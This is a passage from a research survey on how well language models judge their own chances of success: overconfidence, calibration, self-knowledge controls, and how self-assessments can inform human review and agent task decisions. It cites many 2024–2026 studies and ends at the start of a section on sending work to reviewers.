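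US Social Security life tables give the probability that a given guess will fall within the margin. The model's score is that probability, so it doesn't depend on when any particular person died. The researchers define difficulty as one minus the highest probability any guess could achieve.

The eleven models date from 2024 and 2025. With a margin of one year, their average confidence was 34.2%, but the true probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, their average confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%. Confidence therefore rose by 46 percentage points while the true probability rose by 82, or 0.56 points of confidence for each point of true probability.

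Michael and colleagues attribute this hard–easy effect to confidence being a noisy signal of accuracy. Noise is probably not the main cause here, because random errors largely cancel in averages, except near 0 and 100. Sensible caution doesn't explain it well either, because the question states the margin, and a model that knows roughly how widely ages at death vary can tell that a guess will usually fall outside a one-year margin. The models' confidence responded too weakly to the difficulty.

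The table shows how much each model's overconfidence rose with difficulty. A slope of 0 means confidence changed one-for-one with the true probability, and a slope of 1 means confidence did not change with it. The last column shows how often a model's reasoning clearly used specific values from the life tables, as judged by Claude Sonnet 4.

| Model | Type | Slope | Average confidence | Average success | Used table values |
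|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 0.05 | 57% | 54% | 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reasoning | 0.09 | 53% | 54% | 71% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Reasoning | 0.18 | 53% | 54% | 0.1% |
| o3 | Reasoning | 0.19 | 54% | 54% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Chat | 0.19 | 64% | 54% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Reasoning | 0.33 | 50% | 54% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | Chat | 0.60 | 60% | 55% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Chat | 0.78 | 64% | 53% | 0.7% |
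| Llama 3.1 70B | Chat | 0.87 | 72% | 54% | 7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Chat | 0.94 | 60% | 48% | 10% |
| Claude Haiku 3 | Chat | 1.00 | 80% | 53% | 0% |

The slopes average 0.168 for the reasoning models and 0.732 for the chat models. For each one-point rise in the best achievable probability, confidence rose by roughly 0.83 points in the reasoning models and 0.27 in the chat models. Confidence also correlated more strongly with true probability in the reasoning models (0.94) than in the chat models (0.48).

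Almost all the models were about equally successful, so their different slopes must come from how they set their confidence. Memorized life tables may have helped DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3. When Michael and colleagues kept only responses with no sign of such knowledge, the averages barely changed (0.197 and 0.728), but each of these three models had at most 45 of the 751 questions left. Claude Sonnet 3.7 is better evidence that a model can have a low slope without memorizing the tables, because it almost never used their values.

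It is less clear that reasoning itself made the difference. The study classes Gemini 2.5 Flash as a chat model, but its slope matches o3's. It also answered 97% of a set of law school logic questions correctly, as the strongest reasoning models did, whereas Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4 got 42% and 45%. The chat and reasoning labels may not match how much each model reasoned during the test.

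### Difficulty that models do not notice

The difficulty of a LifeEval question is easy to see. In *Wrong and More Confident* (August 2026), Akimitsu made problems harder in a less obvious way, by adding an irrelevant passage. In the study, 38 models answered 60 graduate economics problems with and without the passage, which left the correct answer unchanged but cut accuracy by 12.3 percentage points.

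In separate conversations, the models rated each version's difficulty from 1 to 10 without solving it. They rated the versions with the passage 0.18 points easier on average. That difference may be due to chance (p = 0.07), but there was no sign that the ratings rose to match the extra difficulty.

These results don't measure overconfidence directly, because the models rated difficulty rather than their probability of success. But if their expectations of success followed their ratings, the passage would have raised overconfidence by at least 12 points. Even without the passage, the ratings predicted success poorly. Accuracy was about 67% on each of the two quarters of problems rated easiest, 59% on the third quarter, and 38% on the quarter rated hardest. The models could recognize many of the hardest problems but could not tell easy ones from moderately hard ones.

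Akimitsu also found that the passage lowered accuracy more on problems that models rated as easier, by 18 points in the easiest-rated quarter and 6 in the hardest. Part of this difference arises because accuracy cannot fall below zero. Even without the passage, models failed every attempt at 42% of the problems in the hardest-rated quarter, compared with 14% in the easiest, so the passage could not lower their accuracy on those problems. When Akimitsu kept only the problems a model usually solved without the passage, the trend was half as steep and could have been due to chance.

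Models judge their own competence much better when a question is obviously beyond them. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues gave 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions. A quarter were meant to be unknowable, such as what color a particular kiosk in Madrid was on a particular day. On these, the models typically stated 25% confidence, the chance of guessing correctly among four options. They were right more often than that, so the questions were easier than intended and the models were underconfident.

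Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was severely overconfident on the benchmark's spatial puzzles and questions about exact words in well-known books, but slightly underconfident on the unknowable questions. Hard tasks therefore do not always bring overconfidence. In these tests, they did so mainly when the models failed to notice how hard the task was, or noticed but lowered their confidence too little.

### Comparing weak and strong models

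Michael and colleagues also gave their eleven models 86 law school logic questions, which split them into two groups:

- Seven models got between 29% and 45% right. They overestimated their accuracy by between 26 and 55 points.
- The other four got between 95% and 97% right. Their errors ranged from 15 points too low to 4 points too high.

Luck in the weaker models' scores was only about 5 points, so it cannot explain the difference. But the limit at 100% guarantees part of it, because the stronger models had almost no room to overestimate. There was also no clear trend within the weaker group. Claude Haiku 3 had the lowest accuracy, 29%, and overestimated it by 38 points, while GPT-4o got 36% right and overestimated by 50.

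On science questions and SAT reading questions, where nearly all the models scored above 88%, every model except Llama 3.1 8B was underconfident. For example, o3 got 98% of the reading questions right with an average confidence of 76%. The study's average overconfidence of nine points therefore depends on its mix of easy and hard questions.

A more capable model can also be more overconfident. In another part of the study, the models judged whether given answers were correct, and 52% of the answers were. Claude Sonnet 4 stated an average confidence of 96%, while the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 stated 60%. The prompt told the models that the answers were their own, which may have raised their confidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) found that six open-weight models were up to 26% more confident in their own answers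 than in identical answers from a user. But both Claude models received the same prompt, so its wording does not explain why Claude Sonnet 4 was so much more confident than its predecessor.

Barkan and colleagues compared models in a way that largely avoids shared scores. Their December 2025 experiment tested models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families on 1,140 Python tasks from the BigCodeBench benchmark. Every model was overconfident, even though the prompt warned that failing after predicting success would be "a very costly mistake".

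To look for trends, they ordered the models in each family by average score on four benchmarks. Overconfidence fell at every step among the Claude models, and AUROC appeared to rise. Neither the Llama nor the GPT models showed a trend. Most Claude models still had a lower AUROC than several of the Llama and GPT models.

BigCodeBench was also one of the four benchmarks used to order the models by capability, so a lucky score on it would make a model look both more capable and less overconfident. The effect must be tiny, because BigCodeBench has only a quarter of the weight in the ordering and luck shifts a score on 1,140 tasks by about 1.5 points.

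The small number of models is a bigger limitation. In a family of five models, overconfidence would fall at every step by chance one time in 120, so the Claude trend is unlikely to be a coincidence, even allowing for the three families examined. But the trend appears in only one developer's models, and the newer ones differ from the older ones in many ways besides capability. The other two families showed no trend, which is evidence against a general rule that more capable models are less overconfident. The newest models in the experiment, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in late 2025.

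### Results from late 2026

*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, October 2026) is the most direct recent comparison of weak and strong models. It tested one large open-weight model, GLM-5.2, and two small ones on tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a computer terminal. The tasks came from two benchmarks, an easier one with 100 tasks and a harder one with 89. Each model estimated its chance of success from the task description alone. It then attempted each task 32 separate times, so luck had little effect on its success rate on those tasks.

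| Model | Success, easier benchmark | Overconfidence | Success, harder benchmark | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 73% | 13 points | 62% | 15 points |
| Tmax-9B | 55% | 22 points | 32% | 24 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 38 points | 22% | 41 points |

The weaker models were more overconfident on both benchmarks, but the harder benchmark added only 2 or 3 points to each model's overconfidence. When success fell by 10 points from one benchmark to the other, forecasts fell by 8 or 9. These models adjusted to the harder benchmark much better than LifeEval's older chat models adjusted to narrower margins, though the tasks differ too much for a close comparison.

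Forecasts differed much less between the models than success rates did. On the easier benchmark, the average forecasts work out to about 86% for GLM-5.2, 77% for Tmax-9B and 80% for Qwen3.5-9B. That is a range of 9 points, compared with 31 points for success rates. Tmax-9B is a version of Qwen3.5-9B with further training on terminal tasks. It succeeded 13 points more often than the original, and its forecasts were about 3 points lower, so most of the reduction in overconfidence came from doing better at the tasks.

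Individual tasks show both good and bad forecasts. On one task, Qwen3.5-9B predicted an 18% chance of success and succeeded once in 32 attempts, while GLM-5.2 predicted 96% and succeeded 29 times. On another, both models predicted 88%, but GLM-5.2 succeeded 26 times and Qwen3.5-9B failed every time.

This is good evidence about these three models but weak evidence about models in general, because two of the three are closely related and only one is large.

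Many more models appear on the leaderboard for Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. In the version available after September 2026, the top model answered 54.8% of the questions correctly and had a calibration error of 39 points. The lowest-ranked model answered 2.7% correctly and had an error of 89 points. This kind of calibration error does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, but a model that is almost always wrong can only have such a large error by being overconfident.

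If every model stated 90% confidence on every question, the errors would be about 35 points for the top model and 87 for the bottom one, close to the real figures. The general pattern could therefore arise because models' stated confidence stays high however badly they do. With 2,500 questions, luck in the scores would contribute very little to the pattern.

But accuracy does not determine calibration. The second- and third-ranked models both answered about 46% of the questions correctly, yet one had a calibration error of 20 points and the other 51. A rule that weaker models are more overconfident would not explain this difference.

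The levels on this leaderboard are also unlikely to apply to ordinary questions. Scale Labs and its partner, the Center for AI Safety, accepted a question only if several leading models had failed it or, for multiple-choice questions, had done no better than chance. Some of those failures were probably bad luck, so the screening models would score below their true competence on the chosen questions and look more overconfident than they are.

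On *ConfidenceBench*, published in July 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question. It tied with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview for the best Brier score, 0.103, and a person who answered the questions with internet access scored 0.105. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, worse than Google's models from the previous generation. Five of the 15 models scored worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence.

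In every family that ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested, the larger model of each generation had the better Brier score. They conclude that scale predicts calibration, but the Brier score also rewards accuracy. Refusals also complicate comparisons between developers. Some OpenAI and Google models declined to quote copyrighted books, and the researchers scored each refusal as a random guess made with 25% confidence, which is perfectly calibrated.

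## Testing whether a model knows about itself or about task difficulty

A model can forecast its successes well just by recognizing which tasks are hard for models in general. Suppose a test has 100 easy questions, which a typical model gets right 90% of the time, and 100 hard ones, which it gets right 30% of the time. A typical model that states 90% for every easy question and 30% for every hard one is perfectly calibrated and has an AUROC of 0.81. Anyone who could tell the easy questions from the hard ones could make the same forecasts without knowing which model was taking the test.

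*Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) points out that a question's subject, or whether it is multiple-choice, gives a rough idea of whether a model will get it right. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) notes that a model may become more reliable in practice by lowering its confidence on questions that look hard, without any self-knowledge. Good calibration and discrimination therefore do not show that a model knows about itself.

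### Self-specific controls

To show self-knowledge, a model's forecasts have to contain something that forecasts made without it lack. A tester can check this in several ways:

- Ask another model to predict the target's successes, with the same information that the target has.
- Ask the target the same question about capable AI systems in general. If those answers predict its results equally well, asking about "you" added nothing.
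- Use the share of other models that solve each item as a forecast, then see whether the target's self-assessment improves on it.
- Compare models of similar accuracy on the items where one succeeds and the other fails. General difficulty can't explain which of the two succeeds.

The models in the last comparison need similar accuracy because a difference in ability can look like self-knowledge. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (Moran and Whiting, 2026) gives the example of a model that refuses every question and always says it cannot answer. Compared with a capable model, this model would seem to know its own limits perfectly.

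For the third control, a partial correlation measures what self-assessment adds. Let S be the self-assessment, X the target's score and D the other models' average score on the same item or kind of task:

partial r = (r_SX − r_SD × r_XD) / √[(1 − r_SD²)(1 − r_XD²)]

If self-assessment correlates at 0.5 with the target model's score and at 0.6 with the other models' average, and those two correlate at 0.8 with each other, then controlling for the other models' average reduces the correlation between self-assessment and the target's score from 0.5 to 0.04, which means nearly all of the apparent self-knowledge was knowledge of task difficulty.

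This correction is incomplete when D is a noisy measure of difficulty. In *Confidence Comes from Experience*, models' stated confidence separated right from wrong attempts with an average AUROC of 0.74 among items of equal difficulty, as measured by how many of three other models solved them. But some items that all three solved are harder than others, and a model that recognizes the harder ones will seem to know something about itself.

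### What a gap of 0.01 supports

Suppose model A predicts its own successes with an AUROC of 0.72, and model B predicts A's successes with an AUROC of 0.71. A may simply be the better forecaster. To check, the tester has both models predict B's successes too:

| | Predicting A's successes | Predicting B's successes |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Model B | 0.71 | 0.69 |

Here A scores 0.01 higher than B on both targets. The two self-predictions average 0.705, as do the two predictions of the other model, so neither model has an advantage in predicting itself.

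The gap could also be luck. If A gets 600 of 1,000 questions right, each AUROC has a standard error of about 0.016. Both models rate the same questions, so some of the error cancels when the AUROCs are subtracted. If the errors in the two AUROCs correlate at 0.6, the gap has a standard error of about 0.014, and the tester would need roughly 8,000 questions to distinguish a gap of 0.01 from zero.

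But a small gap does not rule out self-knowledge either. Suppose B also gets 600 questions right, and each model solves 100 that the other fails. AUROC compares each of A's 600 successes with each of its 400 failures, for a total of 240,000 pairs. Only 10,000 of these pairs, about 4%, match a question that only A solved with one that only B solved. If both forecasters do equally well on all the other pairs, an overall gap of 0.01 means a 24-point difference on these 10,000, so one forecaster could be much better at predicting how A differs from B with little effect on the overall AUROC.

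The 0.72 is still evidence that A's confidence helps identify likely failures. The 0.01 is very weak evidence about self-knowledge. A tester who wants to measure self-knowledge should look at the 200 questions where the models differ.

### Predicting one's own correctness

Kadavath and colleagues (2022) reported in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* that larger models, when asked directly, give reasonably calibrated probabilities that their answers are correct. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) tested whether such forecasts depend on self-knowledge. They trained two models of similar size to predict their own and each other's correctness on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. In one version the models saw only the question, and in the other they also saw the answer of the model being predicted.

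| Target | What the forecaster saw | AUROC, Qwen2.5-72B forecasting | AUROC, Llama 3 70B forecasting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Question | 0.763 | 0.732 |
| Llama 3 70B | Question | 0.753 | 0.747 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Question and answer | 0.838 | 0.784 |
| Llama 3 70B | Question and answer | 0.875 | 0.788 |

Qwen predicted Llama's successes better than Llama did, especially when it was given the answers. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's ability to answer more of the questions correctly. Averaged over both targets, as in the example, the AUROC for self-prediction was about 0.01 higher than for cross-prediction without the answers and about 0.02 lower with them. Both differences are weak evidence, since each AUROC has a standard error of about 0.01.

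They also had five smaller models predict themselves and one another without any training. Self-predictions averaged an AUROC of 0.685, and predictions of other models averaged 0.694. Qwen3-8B was the best forecaster for all five targets.

These averages could hide self-knowledge, as in the example. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, found that in pairs of small models, both were right or both were wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to predict from the question alone whether a target model would answer correctly. Some probes read the target's own activations, and others read a different model's.

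Over all the questions, the target's own activations gave little or no advantage. On the questions where the models differed, these activations gave a small advantage for facts, typically 0.02 to 0.03 in AUROC, and none for mathematics. This makes sense if models differ in which facts they have stored, while the difficulty of a mathematics problem depends mostly on the problem.

Selecting these questions probably exaggerates the advantage. A probe reading another model's activations may partly detect whether that model will succeed, which is misleading on questions where the target model has the opposite outcome. But that signal would itself be information in a model's activations about its own success, so the result is still evidence that such information exists, though not that a model can put it into words.

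Moran and Whiting asked 20 models whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks, then checked whether the more confident of two models was also the more successful. The rank correlation between confidence and success averaged 0.04 on general-knowledge questions and disappeared among models of similar accuracy. It remained only on one set of mathematics problems, and mainly when only one model in the pair had training in reasoning. The reasoning models often solved the problem before saying whether they could.

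They also asked representative models the same yes-or-no question 20 times and compared each model's share of yes answers with the consensus of all the models. The consensus predicted a model's successes better in six of seven comparisons. For GPT-4o on mathematics, the AUROC was 0.74 for the consensus and 0.63 for its own answers. This comparison is not entirely fair, because averaging across models cancels errors that a single model repeats every time, so the consensus could predict better even if each model knew something about itself.

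### Knowing which kinds of task are hard

Current models have similar trouble predicting their accuracy on kinds of task instead of single questions. *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (Kim and Moon, 2026) tested 33 models that take images as input, including GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Before answering any test questions, each model predicted its accuracy on tasks such as counting objects or reading charts.

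The open models' predictions correctly indicated which of two kinds of task was harder 52% of the time, barely better than chance. Using the other models' average accuracy instead gave the right answer 94% of the time. A model can predict its overall accuracy well while misjudging which tasks it will find hard. GPT-6.1 Terra predicted an average accuracy of 86% and achieved 87%, but the task on which it expected to do worst, finding details in high-resolution images, was one of its best.

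Kim and Moon then used partial correlations to look for knowledge particular to each model. They compared three signals in the open models:

| Signal | Average partial correlation |
|---|---|
| Accuracy predicted before any attempt | 0.12 |
| Confidence stated right after answering | 0.13 |
| Probability the model assigned to its own answers, five questions per kind of task | 0.26 |

The first figure could be due to chance, since its range of error includes zero, but the third could not. Using other models' answer probabilities on the same questions gave a figure of −0.01. For GPT-6 Luna, the partial correlation was 0.46 using answer probabilities on five questions per kind of task, and −0.03 using stated predictions. Figures for a single model are very uncertain, however, because there are only 11 kinds of task.

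Like the probes, the answer probabilities contained information about the particular model that its statements mostly lacked. But the model has to attempt some questions to produce these probabilities, so they cannot replace a forecast made before any attempt. Training did not solve the problem either. When Kim and Moon trained three models on the models' own past accuracy, the models learned roughly how accurate they were overall on new kinds of task, but not which kinds would be hard for them.

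### Predicting one's own behavior

Asking a model to predict what it will do gives better evidence of self-knowledge than asking whether it will succeed. In 2024, Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict its own responses to hypothetical prompts and trained a second model on the first one's behavior. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that the first model predicted its own responses better than the second model did, which suggests that it had information that was not available from its behavior alone.

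Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, found a similar advantage in models without special training. In one task, a model had to predict a particular word of its response before writing it. Averaged over several such tasks, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.02). *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanation of an answer helped predict that model's other behavior more than an explanation from a different model that had given the same answer.

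Critics of the 2024 study reply that models predict similar models better than dissimilar ones, and that every model is most similar to itself. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Jack Lindsey accepts that models are better at modeling themselves and thinks this is because they have access to their own learned concepts, but he does not think the results demonstrate that models are explicitly aware of their own processing.

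Being better than an outsider at predicting its own behavior would not necessarily make a model better at judging its own competence. It could predict which answer it will give and still be unable to predict whether that answer is right.

Phil Blandfort and Urja Pawar found no clear advantage even for behavior when they asked about general tendencies. In *Strangers to Themselves*, they used nine evaluations of behavior such as lying under pressure, demographic bias and abandoning a correct answer when a user objects. Each evaluation covered a range of situations, and models predicted how often they would behave in a certain way in each one. The researchers then correlated these predictions with how the models actually behaved.

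| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behavior |
|---|---|
| The model's self-report, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's self-report, after seeing the test items | 0.24 |
| The model's answer about capable AI agents in general, after seeing the items | 0.28 |
| Other models' self-reports, averaged, after seeing the items | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behavior, averaged | 0.53 |

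Seeing the items improved the predictions, but asking about the model itself did not. The fairest comparison is with the question about AI agents in general, because averages over other models again benefit from canceling errors. Self-predictions also correlated almost as strongly with other models' behavior (0.25) as with the model's own (0.27). After models saw the items, their self-reports had a partial correlation of 0.12 with their own behavior, controlling for other models' behavior, which is a small sign of self-knowledge.

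Asking about the model itself did change the answers in one way. When a high rate would be harmful, models that saw only a description gave rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

Self-reports from the larger models, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, were no better than those from smaller models. On the four evaluations suited to the comparison, their correlations were only 0.02 higher, with a wide margin of error. Fine-tuning four models on records of their own behavior improved some narrow predictions, but it also changed how the models behaved, so their predictions partly described their behavior before the training. The improvement did not transfer broadly to other evaluations.

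Blandfort and Pawar suggest why these results differ from those of Binder and colleagues. A model's response to a single prompt depends on computation that happens when it reads that prompt, so training might teach it to report the result early. But a rate across many situations is not present in any single computation.

Their design applies directly to tests of competence, but most of their numbers don't, since only one of the nine evaluations measured accuracy. On that evaluation, the correlations were 0.43 for the self-report after seeing the items and 0.40 for the question about AI agents in general. It left little self-knowledge to detect, because the same subjects were mostly hard for every model. Only about 4% of the reliable variation in accuracy was particular to a model, compared with about 97% of the variation on some evaluations of agents following a company's policies.

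### The Self-Execution Benchmark

The benchmark that Ezra, Weizman and Azaria (2025), in *The Self-Execution Benchmark*, built for self-prediction illustrates how hard scores are to interpret without these controls. It has three tests:

- Models predicted which words they would associate with a given word. The best, o4-mini, was right 63% of the time.
- Models predicted whether they would answer a request, some of which were dangerous. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right only 32% of the time.
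- Models sorted groups of four exam questions from easiest to hardest for themselves. Larger models ordered about 70% of pairs correctly and smaller ones about 60%.

Ezra and colleagues compare all of these with a chance level of 50% and conclude that models generally predict themselves poorly. But most of the words offered in the first test never appeared in the models' lists, so always answering "no" would have scored above 50%.

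The sorting test comes closest to measuring a model's knowledge of its own competence. A question the model got wrong counts as harder than one it got right. If it got both right or both wrong, the question that took it more words counts as harder. The reasoning models got 88% of the questions right, so only about one pair in five would contain one right and one wrong answer. The score therefore mainly reflects whether a model can predict how long its answers will be. Some of the 70% score could also come from knowing which questions take any model longer. Having each model sort the questions by how hard they are for another model would test this.

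### Two meanings of metacognition

Researchers disagree about what counts as metacognition. Some require only that a model's forecasts separate likely successes from likely failures. Others require the model to have access to its own internal states.

Moran and Whiting define metacognition as judging an ability without using it, so they do not count a forecast that a reasoning model makes by solving the problem. Someone deciding whether to trust the model's answer would have no reason to ignore that forecast, though it takes about as much computation as an attempt.

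*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) sets a standard that resembles the first control. A model with access to its own state should be able to report on it better than another model can with the same external information. One test compared a model's judgment of the temperature at which it had written a sentence with other models' judgments of the same sentence.

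Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that introspection requires a model to report on itself more accurately than an outsider could, but that this is not enough. A simple program could print "my activations were altered" whenever some internal value got too high. It would have information that outsiders lack, but nobody would say it was monitoring itself. Singh et al. therefore also require evidence that the model represents its own states as states, which accuracy alone cannot provide.

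Lindsey added patterns representing particular concepts to the activations of Claude models, which sometimes detected that something was wrong. In response, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel added a condition that pushed models toward a concept through the prompt alone. Four open-weight models often misidentified this as tampering with their activations, so they may have been detecting anything unusual rather than tampering specifically. Singh and colleagues could not run the test on Lindsey's models, so their results do not settle what those models were doing.

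For most practical purposes, a useful signal is enough, even if it doesn't come from the model itself. In another experiment, Kim and Moon handed entire task categories to a hypothetical stronger system, starting with those where a model predicted it would do worst. On a scale where 0 is a random order and 1 is the best possible order, ordering the categories by the open models' own predictions scored 0.02, while ordering them by the average accuracy of other models scored 0.84.

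| Use | What it requires | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing which answers to check | A useful signal of correctness | Calibration and discrimination on the real tasks |
| Deciding which tasks to hand to a stronger system | A useful signal of correctness | Compare with a forecast from difficulty alone |
| Choosing between two models of similar ability | A signal of correctness that is specific to each model, from any source | Items that only one of the two solves |
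| Predicting behavior that nobody can test directly | Information specific to the model, but not necessarily access to its states | Compare with answers about AI agents in general and with other models' behavior |
| Relying on a model's report that its activations have been altered | Access to its own states | Change the activations in some trials and only the prompt in others |

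## Using self-assessments in human oversight

People who supervise language models can use self-assessments to decide which outputs to check, when an agent should stop or ask for help, which model should get a task, and how much to trust what a model says about its abilities. The self-assessments must meet different requirements for each decision.

| Decision | What the estimates need | What goes wrong without it |
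|---|---|---|
| Which outputs to review, with time for a fixed number | Discrimination | The reviewer might as well pick at random |
| Which outputs to review, using a cutoff such as 90% | Discrimination and calibration | Too many errors get through, or too much goes to review |
| Whether an agent attempts a task, continues or asks for help | Discrimination and calibration at that moment | The agent takes on losing tasks or abandons good ones |
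| Which of several models gets a task | Calibration for every model, and self-specific knowledge if they are about equally able | The most overconfident model gets the work |
| How far to trust a model's forecast about itself | Self-specific knowledge | The forecast describes AI systems in general |

Servajean and Servajean give the extreme case of a model that rates its right answers 100% and its wrong ones 99%. A reviewer who starts with the lowest ratings will find every error, while one who reviews only ratings below 90% will find none.

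### When to attempt a task

Attempting a task with a chance of success p is worth pG − (1 − p)L on average, where G is the gain from success and L the loss from failure. If declining is worth nothing, this gives the threshold mentioned earlier:

p > L / (G + L)

With G = 1 and L = 3, the threshold is 0.75. An agent that estimates its chance of success at 0.80 will attempt the task, for an expected gain of 0.80 × 1 − 0.20 × 3 = 0.20. If it actually succeeds 60% of the time, its average result is 0.60 × 1 − 0.40 × 3 = −0.60 per task.

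An overseer who knows that this agent succeeds only 60% of the time when it reports 0.80 confidence can tell it to decline, which avoids the loss but earns nothing. Earning something requires discrimination, the ability to tell likely successes from likely failures. Suppose half of the tasks have a 95% chance of success and the other half have a 25% chance. The average is still 60%, but an agent that can tell the two groups apart will attempt only the first and gain an average of 0.80 per attempt.

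The threshold is higher if someone else could do the task. If handing the task to a person is worth H, the agent should attempt it only when p is above (L + H) / (G + L). With H = 0.5, the threshold in the example rises from 0.75 to 0.875.

A similar rule applies to reviewing finished work. If an output has probability p of being right, a review costs c, an undetected error costs D and reviewers catch a fraction r of errors, a review is worthwhile when (1 − p)rD is greater than c. With a $10 review, a $200 error and reviewers who catch 80% of errors, a review is worthwhile for any output with less than about a 94% chance of being right.

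### Learning from failed contracts

In the nine-contract experiment by Barkan and colleagues, success paid $1 and failure cost $1. A model's earlier decisions and results stayed in the conversation, and the prompt included an instruction to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence. The contracts came from 271 tasks that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed. Each model went through all 512 possible sequences of nine solvable or unsolvable tasks.

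Accepting every contract would earn nothing on average, and perfect foresight would earn 50 cents per contract. The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 learned to accept fewer contracts and earned much more by the ninth contract. GPT-4.1 hardly changed, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnet models, although it was more capable than some of them. Every model still gave itself a better than even chance of success on average, despite failing half of the tasks it accepted.

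The successful models improved their AUROC only slightly. Their profits came mostly from accepting fewer contracts, which let them use their existing ability to tell solvable tasks from unsolvable ones. Declining contracts at random would not have helped, since half of the remaining ones would still fail. A model that accepts a share s of the solvable tasks and a share u of the unsolvable ones earns (s − u)/2 dollars per contract offered, so a model that accepts everything earns nothing, however well its estimates separate the tasks.

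These results don't show that the models could judge their own particular limits. The models all solved the same tasks and failed the same tasks, so each could have assessed itself accurately just by estimating which tasks were hard in general.

Barkan and colleagues also tested whether the decisions were rational given the models' own estimates. For each level of profit so far, they looked for a confidence threshold that would separate accepted contracts from declined ones. These thresholds matched nearly all the decisions. They also implied that every model was risk-averse and preferred more money to less. Barkan and colleagues concluded that the models made sensible decisions based on inflated estimates.

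This test is fairly easy to pass. The thresholds were fitted to the decisions after the fact, and a model that accepts almost everything will match a low threshold almost perfectly. Each model also wrote its estimate just before its decision in the same reply, which encourages the two to agree. Because the stakes never changed, the experiment could not show whether models adjust their thresholds when failure has worse consequences.

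### When errors cost more

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) varied the penalty for wrong answers. A right answer earned one point, declining earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost between 0.1 and 100 points. At a penalty of 10, a model should answer only if it is at least 91% confident. The models continued to answer almost everything as the penalty rose, even when prompted to use their confidence to decide.

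The models' decisions mostly agreed with their stated confidence at penalties of 5 or less, but less so at 10 and above. These results don't conflict with the contract experiment, which used a penalty of 1.

Wang and colleagues then applied the correct threshold to the models' stated confidence, instead of letting the models decide whether to answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, this improved the results of all ten models at high penalties. But every model still scored below zero, so it would have done better by never answering. An overseer can apply the correct threshold, but this will still fail if the model's stated confidence is too high.

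### Declining the least certain answers

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o 1,000 four-option factual questions, then repeated them with a fifth option for declining to answer. GPT-4o's accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 63.7% to 69.1%.

To get this gain, GPT-4o declined 57% of the questions. Its wrong answers fell from 36% of all questions to 13%, but its right answers also fell, from 64% to 30%. By the decision rule, this was worthwhile only if the harm from a wrong answer is more than about 1.5 times the benefit of a right one. With L = 3, declining those questions reduced the average loss per question from 0.45 to 0.10, but declining every question would have been better still.

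GPT-4o did not use all the information in its confidence when deciding which questions to answer. Kumaran and colleagues measured that confidence from the probabilities the model gave the answer options and reported an AUROC of 0.90. If the confidence values follow bell curves, the model would have been about 94% accurate had it answered the same number of questions but chosen those where it was most confident. Its actual accuracy was lower, perhaps partly because the prompt included a warning that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one.

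To test whether a model's confidence affects how often it declines to answer, researchers added patterns associated with high or low confidence to the activations of another model, Gemma 3 27B. The share of questions it declined ranged from 66.5% with the strongest low-confidence pattern to 7.0% with the strongest high-confidence one. This is strong evidence that the patterns affect declining, but weaker evidence that they represent confidence alone. The researchers found the patterns by comparing cases where the model strongly preferred its best answer to declining with cases where it preferred it only slightly, so the patterns could include a direct tendency to decline.

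The researchers also told models to decline when their confidence was below a stated level. All four models could follow such instructions, but Gemma did not follow the first wording at most thresholds. The researchers tried 20 paraphrases before choosing one that worked, so an overseer who relies on such an instruction should test its exact wording.

An overseer can instead apply a cutoff to a model's token probabilities. Cacioli kept only the half of each model's trivia answers with the highest confidence:

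| Model | Accuracy on all answers | Accuracy on the more confident half | Average gain per kept answer, if G = 1 and L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Base | 47.8% | 74.0% | −0.04 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 58.4% | 82.8% | 0.31 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 62.7% | 80.1% | 0.20 |

The base model improved the most, by 26 points, but its accuracy on the kept answers was still just below the 75% threshold. A large improvement from declining to answer some questions doesn't mean the remaining answers are good enough to use without review.

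### Sending work to reviewers

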